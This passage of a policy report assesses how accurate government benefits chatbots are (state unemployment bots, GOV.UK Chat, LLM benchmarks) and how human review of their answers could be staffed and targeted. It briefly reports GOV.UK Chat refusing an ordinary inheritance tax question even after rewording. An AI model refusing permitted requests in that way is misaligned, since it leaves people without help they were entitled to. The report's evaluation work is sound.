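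The chatbots did badly overall, but nearly all of the failures came from the older, rule-based ones. On the health question, all five generative chatbots gave a relevant reply, compared with only one of the 20 rule-based chatbots. An agency that chose a rule-based chatbot purely to avoid invented answers would get many useless ones, at least if its chatbot were as badly built as most of these.

The audit gave credit for replies that were "meaningfully helpful", meaning they addressed the question or linked to a page that did. This standard is fairly lenient and does not require checking every statement in a reply. It can also be harsh. Texas's chatbot is not among the 14 successes because it passed the user to a live agent at the first question, though that may have been the best outcome of all. Utah's offered chat only during business hours and did not respond at any of the times the researchers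 tried it.

Some states had measured something other than whether their chatbots' answers were correct. Georgia claimed that its chatbot "accurately identified requests 99% of the time", but identifying a request is only the first step towards answering it, and the chatbot could not answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot had won an award for innovation but failed all three questions.

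Unhelpful replies also differ in the harm they do. Most of the 17 chatbots that failed the question about documents admitted that they could not answer or offered a different question. A count of helpful replies gives New Jersey's outdated pandemic notice the same weight as the other 16 failures, but a count of serious errors would set it apart. The notice, left over from an emergency programme, is also the only result in the audit connected to one.

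The researchers then gave the five generative chatbots a longer test of eleven questions. They chose types of question that language models tend to answer with made-up information, and areas of law that differ between states.

| State | Correct | Wrong or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
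| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| All five | 39 | 7 | 9 |

Michigan's score is uncertain because Ho and colleagues describe both of its answers about base periods as wrong in their discussion but mark one of them as correct in their table. They also call Indiana's reply about a claimant with $7,000 of earnings erroneous in one place and correct in another. Such slips are easy to make when marking replies about unfamiliar rules, which is a good reason to have two experts mark each reply.

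All seven wrong or unverifiable answers concerned a number or a date. Five were the Michigan, Florida and South Dakota chatbots' mistakes about base periods and earnings requirements. Indiana's chatbot gave the job-search requirement as three efforts a week, when the state requires two. Mississippi's gave $780 as the minimum earnings for the whole base period, when a claimant must have earned that much in her best quarter.

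The chatbots did well when the rules themselves were the difficult part. One user claimed to "know for a fact" that people who leave a job because they are dissatisfied can still get benefits. None of the chatbots confirmed this. Four explained the general rules and mentioned that unsafe or illegal conditions could be a good reason to leave. Florida's only thanked her and offered more help.

This pattern is worrying for emergency programmes because they have many cut-off dates, income thresholds and payment formulas. It is fairly easy to act on, since software can recognise a number or a date in a reply. But a sample of five chatbots and seven errors is too small to show that other mistakes are rare.

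The seven errors were not equally serious, although the table shows one wrong answer each for Indiana, Mississippi and Florida. A claimant who believed Indiana's chatbot would do one unnecessary job search a week. A Mississippi worker who earned $300 in each of three quarters would think her $900 was enough and waste time on a claim bound to fail. Florida's error could stop an eligible person from claiming at all.

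Eleven questions are also far too few to rank the chatbots. Indiana's result is 91 per cent, but even if the questions had been a random sample, its true rate could have been anywhere from 59 to almost 100 per cent. Results also go out of date. When the researchers first tested Indiana's chatbot in August 2024, it got an earnings requirement wrong and linked to the handbook that contradicted its answer. By July 2025 it stated the requirement correctly.

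### GOV.UK Chat and what "90 per cent accurate" means

The UK's tests of GOV.UK Chat were much bigger. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 users of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the accuracy score rose from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. The team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the app study. The team used both subject experts and automated tools.

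Samples of that size leave little room for luck, so the doubts are about what the figure counts. Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of the government's published content, so one missing condition was enough to fail it. The team reports that inaccurate answers often addressed only part of a question. Ninety per cent is a respectable score against such a strict standard, but the other 10 per cent combines trivial omissions, omissions that cost people money and plain falsehoods. Anywhere from almost none to most of these errors could be serious, and a single accuracy score cannot show how many are. The team had assessed accuracy and completeness separately since its first trial, described in Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), so publishing both figures would have been a good start.

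The chatbot answers only 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If its accuracy score covers only the questions it answered, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

Users' opinions do not show how often the chatbot is wrong. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73 per cent found the chatbot useful, but the team analysed only 45 responses. More importantly, a user who receives a convincing wrong answer will probably find it useful too.

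Outside testers found mistakes soon after the public launch in May 2026. Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked whether a £1,000 pay rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare, a government contribution to childcare costs. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". In fact, the limit is £100,000. His new salary would have been exactly that, so the chatbot may have been right that he would stay eligible. But its reason was false, and a parent who relied on it when considering the next pay rise could lose the whole benefit. Experts should therefore mark the explanation as well as the conclusion.

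Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* describes more ordinary failures. When a writer for the consumer group asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot refused to answer, even after she reworded the question. When she asked about tax on rental income, it correctly gave the £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but left out that landlords have to choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also omitted the new digital reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000, though it explained them in detail when she asked about them by name.

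The chatbot therefore had access to the rule but did not mention it to a landlord who didn't know it existed. Similarly, the Canadian students needed to hear about a second benefit before it closed. A test of precise questions would never reveal this kind of omission, because anyone who can ask the precise question already knows most of the answer.

Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reported that performance had held steady since the soft launch in March. In the human review section of its earlier record, DSIT describes users checking the linked pages for themselves. This relies on users to catch the inaccurate 10 per cent of answers, although they are the people least likely to recognise them.

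### Tests of general language models

Some larger studies have tested general language models instead of government chatbots. Their results matter because many people will ask these models about benefits and agencies build their own chatbots on them.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, generated more than 22,000 questions of the kind citizens ask and compared the answers of models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o with GOV.UK. It found the models generally accurate but very uneven, with a "long tail" of bad answers. One model told somebody caring for an orphaned child that she could get Guardian's Allowance only if the child had died. Another told a pregnant woman that she could claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. An average score would not show either the wrong "no" in the first case or the wrong "yes" in the second.

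According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models rarely replied that they did not know the answer, and their long replies often buried the important facts. Accuracy fell when the researchers asked for shorter replies, so an agency that tells its chatbot to be brief should run its test again afterwards. The researchers also used synthetic questions and did not restrict the models to official pages, so the study cannot show how often a well-built government chatbot would make the same mistakes.

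Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance scheme. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, assembled 459 questions, each with an average of about seven criteria, which SNAP policy experts validated. The published scores come from a random subset of 230 questions. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 76.93 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90 per cent. Six models had scored above 70 per cent by then, whereas none did in the original study in June.

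Claude Opus 5's score of 77 per cent is the share of all the criteria that its replies met, not the share of questions it answered correctly. One published question is how long unused benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri after a person loses eligibility. According to the experts' notes, Missouri removes them 274 days after issue, whether or not the person has used the card. The model in the example told the user that it could not find out which of two federal options Missouri had chosen, and advised her to spend the money within nine months of each deposit. She would lose nothing by following that advice, even though the reply lacks a fact that the experts wanted.

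Another language model did the marking. Vals AI compared the model's marks with those of experts and found that they agreed 80.6 per cent of the time. The model failed 15 criteria that the experts had passed and passed 7 that the experts had failed, so the published scores may be slightly too low. This level of agreement is tolerable for comparing models, but an agency that wants to know whether 2 or 4 per cent of its replies contain a serious error cannot rely on automated marks that differ from the experts' about a fifth of the time. The agency needs people to read at least the replies about eligibility, money and deadlines.

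The June study's most useful finding for chatbot design is that models did much better when they could hold a conversation. They averaged 28.2 per cent when they had to answer at once without searching the web, 32.7 per cent with web search alone, 52.7 per cent with conversation alone, and 58.4 per cent with both. A careful clerk would ask the café owner which loan she means, and a chatbot apparently benefits from doing the same. A test that allows only one reply to each question will therefore underrate a chatbot that asks good questions.

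Vals AI's experts noticed that the models did worse on local procedures that states do not publish and, generally, on recent changes in the law. For example, the models scored lower on average on questions about immigrants' eligibility after the federal law HR1, although they did fairly well on questions about the new exceptions to work requirements. In the first weeks of an emergency programme, every rule is recent and officials have yet to write down many of the procedures. This is a reason to expect chatbots to do worse than they would on an established benefit, but only testing can show how much worse.

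### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Other published results are even harder to compare. Canada's Auditor General asked the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it answered two correctly. With so few questions, the true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. A small test can still show that something is badly wrong, as this one did. The agency has since introduced a generative version, and the audit of the old version is not evidence of how accurate the new one is.

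No error rate exists for MyCity, the generative chatbot that New York City launched for business owners in October 2023. Ho and colleagues cite press reports that it wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The city had not taken it down by April 2024. These mistakes were serious enough to justify action whatever the overall error rate. But people looking for bad answers don't usually count the good ones, so nobody can tell from these reports whether MyCity was wrong once in ten replies or once in a thousand.

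The same reply would score differently even on the careful tests. Suppose a chatbot's answer about a relief loan meets six of an expert's seven criteria but omits the payroll condition, so the café owner who hired nobody until March would call it wrong. It would score 86 per cent under Vals AI's method but count as inaccurate under the GOV.UK standard. In the three-question Stanford audit it would probably count as helpful, especially if it included a link.

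The tests also differ in how hard the questions were and how much time the models had. Claude Opus 5 ran for about 30 minutes to get its benchmark score, whereas GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to reply. The scores of 90 and 77 per cent therefore do not show that GOV.UK Chat is the more accurate of the two, and it would be a mistake to set a legal pass mark of "90 per cent" without stating what it measures.

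### Comparing the chatbot with staff

An agency deciding whether to require review needs to know how accurate the chatbot is compared with the people who would otherwise answer questions or would check its answers. According to LBC, Ian Murray, the UK minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". He may be right, but the Government Digital Service's account of the pilots compares the chatbot with consumer AI assistants and gives no accuracy figure for call-centre staff.

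According to Ho and colleagues, the United States has no public data on the accuracy of the chatbots or call centres that serve people claiming unemployment insurance or SNAP. The federal tax authority has measured the accuracy of its telephone answers for decades, so the lack of data is a choice rather than a technical problem.

Staff and chatbots usually receive different questions. People may save complicated problems for staff, or prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing ones. If staff get all the hard cases, their error rate could be higher even though they know more. Ho and colleagues recommend adjusting for the type and difficulty of the questions. A simpler solution is to ask both the same questions. Testers can phone the helpline with questions from the chatbot test, write down the replies, and have experts mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from staff and which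 from the chatbot.

A comparison of the chatbot with staff should include people who never get through to staff. Researchers who made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021 found that fewer than 40 per cent of calls to unemployment agencies reached a live representative. If staff answered 40 out of 100 callers and got 90 per cent right, they would give 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and 60 callers would get no answer. A chatbot that answered all 100 and got 85 per cent right would give 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, which varies by question.

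Testing both on the same questions also gives an early idea of what review could achieve. Suppose an agency puts 200 questions to its chatbot and its staff, with these invented results:

| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 160 | 18 |
| Chatbot wrong | 14 | 8 |

The chatbot answered 178 questions correctly and the staff 174, so their overall accuracy was similar. But staff correctly answered 14 of the 22 questions that the chatbot got wrong, and these are the errors that a reviewer from the same team would be most likely to correct. Both got the other 8 wrong, perhaps because the guidance was unclear, in which case the agency would do better to rewrite it than to hire reviewers. The staff were also wrong on 18 questions that the chatbot got right, so a confident reviewer could replace a good answer with a bad one.

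## Choosing which answers a person checks, and when

The staff in that invented test could have corrected 14 of the chatbot's 22 wrong answers, but only if they had seen those answers before users acted on them. A reviewer may be too slow to do this if the agency sends her every answer, but if it selects answers poorly, she will spend her day reading ones that were already fine.

### What each form of review catches and costs

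Pre-approved answers take the least staff time per question. If a relief scheme needs 200 of them and each takes half an hour to write and check, the work takes 100 hours, or about three days for a team of five. The chatbot can then give those answers to any number of people within seconds. The official who checks them has time to compare the wording with the legislation, so she can catch a missing condition or a mistake that came from the agency's own website. But she has to repeat the work whenever the rules change. Pre-approved answers therefore suit facts that are the same for everyone, such as the closing date or the maximum loan.

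Prewritten answers can sometimes cover personal questions too. *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, from the US non-profit Code for America, recommends that agencies start with templated answers to common questions and let users click through the options. Code for America worked with Maryland on a chatbot for Summer EBT, a grocery benefit for families with school-age children. The chatbot helped parents find out whether they needed to apply or whether the state had already certified them. That depends on each family's circumstances, but it involves so few facts that staff can write an answer for every case.

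Pre-send review can catch a missing payroll condition, but it is slow. If the café owner writes at nine in the evening, she probably waits until morning. Users of GOV.UK Chat, which has no such check, were more satisfied when the Government Digital Service simulated faster answers. The service is considering showing people the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, which an agency could not do if a person had to check the answer first. Pre-send review also takes staff time for every question, so it makes sense only where a mistake would be expensive.

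A human intermediary costs even more because she handles the whole conversation. In return, she can ask which loan the café owner means and notice if she has misunderstood the reply. But dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), which discusses a trial for staff at the UK's Department for Education, warns that an AI tool for staff saves no time on simple questions they can answer from memory. Its users also need to know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Using an intermediary therefore suits complicated questions and experienced workers, who are scarce in an emergency.

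Reviewing a sample takes little staff time and does not delay answers. If two officials split 200 conversations and spend three minutes on each, they finish in five hours. They will find the common faults, but a random sample of that size has only an 18 per cent chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers. At 10,000 questions a day, that error would affect ten people daily. Officials can improve their chances of finding such errors by also reading conversations that software flags as suspicious. Canada's trial chatbot, AI Answers, used both human experts and automated scoring, according to the Government of Canada (2025).

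Reviewing past conversations can also reveal faults that no single user would report. During its web pilot, the Government Digital Service noticed that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how people had phrased their questions, so the team enabled it to ask for clarification. This helped later users, but not those who had already left without an answer.

The value of handover depends on what staff can do that the chatbot can't. New York tried adding live chat to Wanda, the virtual assistant for WIC, which provides food and other support to mothers and young children. Nearly half of Wanda's users thought they were starting an application. But local agencies run the programme, and the state's live-chat staff could not see applicants' records, so they often had to refer people elsewhere. Code for America and the state decided to improve the chatbot instead. Handover suits questions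 such as "Where is my payment?" if the person who takes over can open the file.

### A rule for sorting questions

An agency can combine these forms of review by sorting questions as they arrive. The chatbot gives pre-approved answers to questions about fixed facts. Questions about an applicant's own eligibility, amount, deadline or repayment go to a human reviewer before the chatbot replies. The chatbot answers the rest immediately, and reviewers check a sample of those answers.

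| What the café owner asks | What happens |
|---|---|
| "When does the scheme close?" | The chatbot gives a pre-approved answer |
| "What is the maximum loan?" | The chatbot gives a pre-approved answer |
| "Can I get this loan if I started trading in January?" | A person checks the answer before she gets it |
| "How much could I borrow with two employees?" | A person checks the answer before she gets it |
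| "My first employee left. Do I have to repay the loan?" | A person checks the answer before she gets it |
| "Why won't the form accept my file?" | The chatbot answers, and staff may read the conversation later |

A person checks the chatbot's answer when an error could cost the café owner a grant or leave her with a debt. These answers also tend to involve numbers and dates, which accounted for all seven wrong or unverifiable answers in the longer Stanford test. A wrong "no" may also confirm people's belief that they don't qualify. According to Ho and colleagues, only a quarter of unemployed Americans applied for unemployment insurance in 2022, and most of those who did not apply thought they were ineligible. Some of them were surely right, but a chatbot that wrongly told the others they were ineligible would give them even less reason to apply.

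The wording of a question is an unreliable guide to whether it is personal. A café owner who asks, "Can a business that opened in January get the loan?" does not mention herself, but she will rely on the answer as much as if she had. A better test is whether the question gives facts that somebody has to apply a rule to. The software should also look at the whole conversation, because a question like "What about March?" cannot be understood without the previous message.

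Sorting only the questions would miss some dangerous answers. If the café owner asks how to apply and mentions that she works alone, the chatbot may add that she does not qualify. The software should also check the draft answer, and hold it if it tells the user whether she qualifies, what she will get, when she must act or what she owes. When its classification is uncertain, the software should send the question to a person. This will flag some harmless answers and waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but an unreviewed answer that wrongly tells someone she does not qualify could cost her the whole grant.

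An agency can test this rule with the same questions it uses to test the chatbot. Experts have already marked the serious errors, so the agency only needs to count how many the software would have flagged. If users keep asking a question that goes to sampled review, staff can write a pre-approved answer to it.

### Caddy and its supervisors

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice across England and Wales, has a supervisor and an adviser handle its chatbot's answers before they reach clients. Its branches in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built the chatbot, Caddy. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process. When a client asks a question, the adviser puts it to Caddy, which searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft,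 makes any edits and presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client.

Supervisors approved every answer in this design. The software's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, confirms that advisers see only approved answers, or the supervisor's comments if she rejects one. A later description, *Building better frontline services*, says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed". By then, more than 40 offices were using Caddy and about 70 more were waiting for it. Supervisors in some offices may have stopped checking every answer, or the later description may just be worded more loosely.

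Trial results for the AI assistant Caddy are encouraging. According to *Caddy*, a project summary from the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and its partners, 80 per cent of the drafts in a randomised trial were good enough to pass to advisers unchanged. An answer took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check. Advisers who had Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice. They were also one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, which says the results came from over 1,000 calls.

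The 80 per cent is the share of Caddy's drafts that supervisors approved, though Stanford Justice Innovation takes it to be the share that were right. A supervisor can edit a correct draft because it is badly written, or approve a wrong one because she misunderstands the same point. To find out how many errors got through, an agency would need independent experts to mark the approved answers. An adviser's confidence does not show that her advice was right either.

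The estimates of time saved also measure different things. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that response time fell from ten minutes to four, while More Radio reports that the average call fell from eight minutes to four. For a chatbot that the public uses directly, the four-minute total is the more useful figure because it shows that pre-send review can be quick when a supervisor is available, but it doesn't show how long people would wait in a crisis. If the 1,000 calls came from Stanford Justice Innovation's pilot, which ran for four to six weeks in six offices, each office handled only about six to eight of them per working day.

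Even so, some advisers found that supervisor review slowed them down and wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. Citizens Advice has been exploring whether to let experienced advisers do this. It also hopes to build a bank of vetted answers that need no further review, which might eventually allow Caddy to answer basic questions from the public. Citizens Advice started by checking every answer but has been moving towards something like the sorting rule.

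SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes an event where someone asked whether the supervisor's check was unnecessary and whether Citizens Advice would do more good by spending the money on training. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice replied that the check was a crucial safeguard where accuracy was paramount, though he expected to automate answers that were consistently correct. A count of the serious errors supervisors had caught would have strengthened his reply. The trial suggests that about a fifth of the drafts needed some change, so the checks were probably useful, but not all of those changes would have mattered to a client.

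Checking Caddy's drafts also replaced some of supervisors' existing work, because trainee advisers were already bringing them difficult questions. Most government chatbots lack this advantage. An agency that adds reviewers to a public chatbot creates a new task and has to find people to do it.

### The Los Angeles pilot

Nava, a US company that builds digital public services, left the checking to caseworkers in Los Angeles County. *Introducing our pilot with Imagine LA* (2025) explains that Nava added a chatbot to Benefit Navigator, an online tool that covers nearly 40 benefit programmes and tax credits. Caseworkers could ask the chatbot about eligibility or paperwork while helping a client, then decide what to pass on. Like Caddy, the chatbot dealt mostly with ordinary benefits, so neither example shows how the arrangement would work in an emergency programme.

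The chatbot's design made checking fairly easy. According to Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, each answer came with quotations from official documents and links to the originals. The language model indicated which paragraphs it had used, and ordinary software then copied the text, so the model could not invent a quotation. A caseworker could compare the answer with the rule in a few seconds, but she still had to do so, because a genuine quotation can accompany a wrong conclusion. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) put the difficult questions from their randomised experiment to Nava's chatbot. It got 85 per cent right, which would leave caseworkers with many errors to catch.

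Chen, Esposito and colleagues' *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers from six organisations. About 65 per cent of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites that took in clients quickly than at those that worked with the same people long term. The heaviest users were at sites where staff took part in training and managers and colleagues kept encouraging them.

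Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports why some caseworkers did not use the tool. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer or preferred official websites. The chatbot also lacked local information, such as nearby shelters. Some caseworkers worried that its rules were out of date and wanted every answer to show when the rules were last updated. That date would be even more useful in an emergency programme, where guidance may change twice in a month.

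Caseworkers may have stopped asking the chatbot about things they had learned, so the decline does not mean that they gave clients worse answers. But it shows that an agency cannot assume its staff will consult a chatbot just because they have one. An agency that relies on intermediaries should count how often they use the tool and find out what they do when they don't. Making the chatbot compulsory would raise the count but might not improve the answers, because a caseworker in a hurry could open it and ignore it.

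The pilot also suggests keeping intermediaries to help applicants understand the answers, apart from any errors they catch. Chen and colleagues report that the chatbot's answers averaged a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade (about age 13). Caseworkers could put the answers into plainer language and improve the chatbot's translations. Applicants who can't understand a correct answer need this help as much as they need someone to check it.

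### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose that a chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day, that a reviewer spends three minutes on each answer and that she has 6.5 working hours. To check everything, the agency needs:

10,000 × 3 ÷ 60 ÷ 6.5 = 76.9, so 77 reviewers

If the sorting rule flags 15 per cent of the answers, it needs:

1,500 × 3 ÷ 60 ÷ 6.5 = 11.5, so 12 reviewers

We can estimate what the smaller team would miss by assuming that 10 per cent of all answers are wrong, that the flagged answers contain 70 per cent of the errors and that reviewers fix 80 per cent of the errors they see. We also assume, generously, that reviewers never spoil a correct answer.

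| | No review | Review of the flagged 15% | Review of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0 | 12 | 77 |
| Wrong answers that reviewers see | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers that they fix | 0 | 560 | 800 |
| Wrong answers that users receive | 1,000 | 440 | 200 |

Of the 440 errors that remain under selective review, the software never flagged 300, and reviewers read but missed the other 140. Selective review takes 12 reviewers, who each fix about 47 errors per day. Reviewing every answer takes another 65 reviewers, who each fix fewer than four per day.

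All of these inputs are assumptions, and the one about flagging is the hardest to meet. It requires 47 per cent of flagged answers to be wrong, compared with 3.5 per cent of the rest. If the software flagged 15 per cent of answers at random, reviewers would see 150 errors and fix 120, leaving 880. An agency with a poor sorting rule would therefore pay for 12 reviewers but correct few of the errors.

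Three minutes per answer is plausible but unproven. The closest comparison is Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, which describes a British charity's tests of software that drafts letters to people after they have received advice. Over 45 per cent of the letters needed no changes, and another 47 per cent took less than two or three minutes to edit. Checking answers about a relief scheme with new rules might take longer. At six minutes per answer, the agency would need 154 reviewers to check every answer, or 24 to check only the flagged ones.

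Full review looks less expensive when compared with the cost of the errors it fixes. If each reviewer costs 300 a day, the extra 65 reviewers cost 19,500 and fix 240 more errors, which is about 81 per error. In the earlier illustration, half of the people who heard a wrong "no" gave up a grant of 5,000, so the average loss was 2,500. The extra reviewers would pay for themselves if only one in thirty of the errors they fixed caused a loss of that size. The case for selective review therefore depends less on wages than on whether the agency can find 77 people who know the scheme.

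At low volumes, an agency can often have a person check every answer. Horton reported 15,000 questions in roughly the first two months of GOV.UK Chat, or a few hundred a day. At 300 a day, three reviewers could check every answer. An agency that manages this in quiet times may not discover that full review fails in a crisis until one happens.

### When demand rises tenfold

With 100,000 questions a day and the same assumptions, full review needs 770 reviewers and selective review needs 116. Users would receive 2,000 wrong answers a day under full review and 4,400 under selective review. If the agency still has its original 12 reviewers, they can check 1,560 answers a day, but 15,000 flagged answers arrive. The queue is almost nine working days long by the end of the first day and 43 working days long by the end of the fifth, so some users will get their checked answer after the scheme has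 closed.

A tenfold increase is not an extreme assumption. According to Ho and colleagues, new claims for regular US unemployment insurance early in the pandemic were 11 to 33 times as high as in the previous three months, excluding the new emergency programmes. Nobody knows whether questions to a chatbot would grow as fast as claims did. If they grew 33-fold, selective review would need 381 people. Telephone service had already failed by then, as the waits of eight hours or more in Florida and Wyoming show.

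Agencies could not hire enough staff to handle the surge. Minnesota's unemployment agency, which had about 1,500 staff, called the 4,000 it needed impractical. Florida did better than most, increasing its staff by about 93 per cent. The same growth would turn 12 reviewers into 23, but the tenfold surge would require 116.

New staff also take time to become useful. People who decide unemployment claims usually train for six to eight weeks. A reviewer who started training when the SBA reopened to all businesses in June 2020 would have finished after the money for advances ran out. Hiring can also slow an agency down at first, because senior staff have to teach the recruits. After California took on extra people early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times as long. Reviewing chatbot answers may need less training than deciding claims, but the reviewer still has to know the rules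 well enough to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

Even 12 and 77 are minimum figures for an ordinary day. They leave almost no spare time for sickness or a busy morning, and they assume that everyone asks only once. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) explains why that assumption fails, using Missouri's call centres for food assistance, where callers had to complete an interview to get benefits. On average, 54.5 per cent of calls ended without reaching anyone. Some applicants called ten times or more, and every new attempt made the queue worse. Standard staffing formulas recommend too few staff because they assume that people who hang up never call back.

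A café owner who hears nothing for three hours will probably ask the chatbot again or phone. If one in five people with a flagged question asks twice, 1,500 answers become 1,800, and the agency needs 14 reviewers instead of 12. The agency can avoid some of this extra work by telling people when to expect a reply and merging their repeated questions. Daw and colleagues also find that shortening each call can achieve the same improvement with fewer extra staff. Here, if the reviewer's screen shows the relevant rule beside the draft and this cuts the check from three minutes to two, 8 people can review the 1,500 flagged answers instead of 12.

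### When waiting does more harm than a wrong answer

The most serious objection to pre-send review is that people need emergency money quickly. During the pandemic, the share of first unemployment payments that arrived within three weeks fell from about 90 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, and about 250,000 people waited more than 70 days. Slow chatbot answers didn't cause those delays, but a review queue would have made people wait even longer before they could apply. Someone who can't pay the rent on Friday may prefer a probably correct answer now to a certain one next week.

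In the staffing example, this objection succeeds if more than about 41 per cent of the people with flagged questions leave before their answer arrives. Without review, 800 of these 1,500 people get a right answer. With review, 1,360 would get one if everybody waited. If a share *x* of them leaves early, review gives 1,360 × (1 − *x*) right answers, which equals 800 when *x* is about 0.41.

But if only 10 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong, 1,350 people get a right answer without review and 1,470 with it. Review then does more harm than good if more than about 8 per cent of people leave. The more accurate the chatbot is, the less delay its users should have to accept. This calculation treats no answer as equally bad as a wrong one, which often understates the value of review, because someone who gets no answer may ask elsewhere, while someone wrongly given a clear "no" probably won't.

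Fixed answers are the most useful way for an agency to reduce the wait in a surge. The chatbot could ask the café owner whether she was trading on 15 February and whether she had someone on the payroll by then, instead of letting her type her question. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of replies, and staff can approve an answer for each in advance. If this settled four out of five flagged questions, the tenfold surge would need 24 reviewers instead of 116. Some people will press the wrong button, and others, such as the owner of a seasonal business that closes every winter, won't fit the categories. They need a "none of these" option that leads to a person.

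Provisional answers are also useful, but they can do harm if they guess the result. A provisional "yes" may persuade the café owner to spend money she will have to repay, and she may never read the correction. It would be safer for the chatbot to give her the approved text of the rule, tell her that a person is checking her case and say when she will hear back. It should also tell her not to give up on applying while she waits. This advice protects her from a wrong "no", although it will bring in some applications from people who don't qualify, which other staff will have to process.

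Callbacks help most when the agency sorts its queue by deadline instead of arrival time. If 1,000 of the 15,000 people with flagged questions have a deadline within two days, twelve reviewers can check all the chatbot's answers to them on the first day and leave people with a month to spare until later. A text message may work better than a call, because Code for America found that people often use government services on public transport or in breaks between jobs.

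This only works if the agency knows how to contact the café owner and when her chance to apply will end. The chatbot should ask for her phone number or email address before she leaves. The end date is harder to know in a scheme with a fixed budget, because the money can run out before the official closing date. For such a scheme, the agency should use daily spending to estimate when the money will run out, and treat that date as everyone's deadline.

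## Making sure the reviewer catches errors

The staffing examples assumed that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the wrong answers they read and never make a right one wrong. Real reviewers may fall well short. People tend to accept a machine's wrong suggestions, which researchers call automation bias, and sometimes reject correct ones. A reviewer's rescue rate is the share of wrong answers she corrects, and her spoil rate is the share of right answers she makes wrong. The best evidence on both rates comes from an experiment on food assistance, a non-emergency benefit, and it casts doubt on the assumption that human review always helps.

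### What 125 caseworkers did with a chatbot's suggestions

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, help people apply for a dozen or more programmes but do not decide claims. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by modelling them on mistakes that government eligibility workers had made. For one question, caseworkers had to decide whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for elderly or disabled clients and no for most others, so caseworkers had to know the rule and check the client's details.

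A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions without chatbot suggestions, and the other 94 saw a suggestion with every question. Language models wrote the suggestions, but the researchers selected them in advance to control how many were wrong. Each caseworker in this second group saw between 0 and 21 wrong suggestions, so the accuracy of the suggestions ranged from 100 to 53 per cent. The average accuracy in the table is calculated from the number of caseworkers who saw each version.

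| What the caseworkers saw | Number of caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | – | 49% |
| A chatbot that was 53–73% accurate | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| A chatbot that was 80–93% accurate | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| A chatbot that was 96–100% accurate | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot improved caseworkers' scores by an average of 40 per cent relative to what they scored alone. But an agency considering mandatory review also needs to know that caseworkers in all three groups scored lower than the chatbot suggestions they were shown. Those with the best chatbots would have gained more than 20 percentage points by copying every suggestion without reading the question.

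Part of the problem was that caseworkers ignored correct suggestions. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. They also followed wrong suggestions. The researchers looked separately at 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the rest of the test.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
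|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
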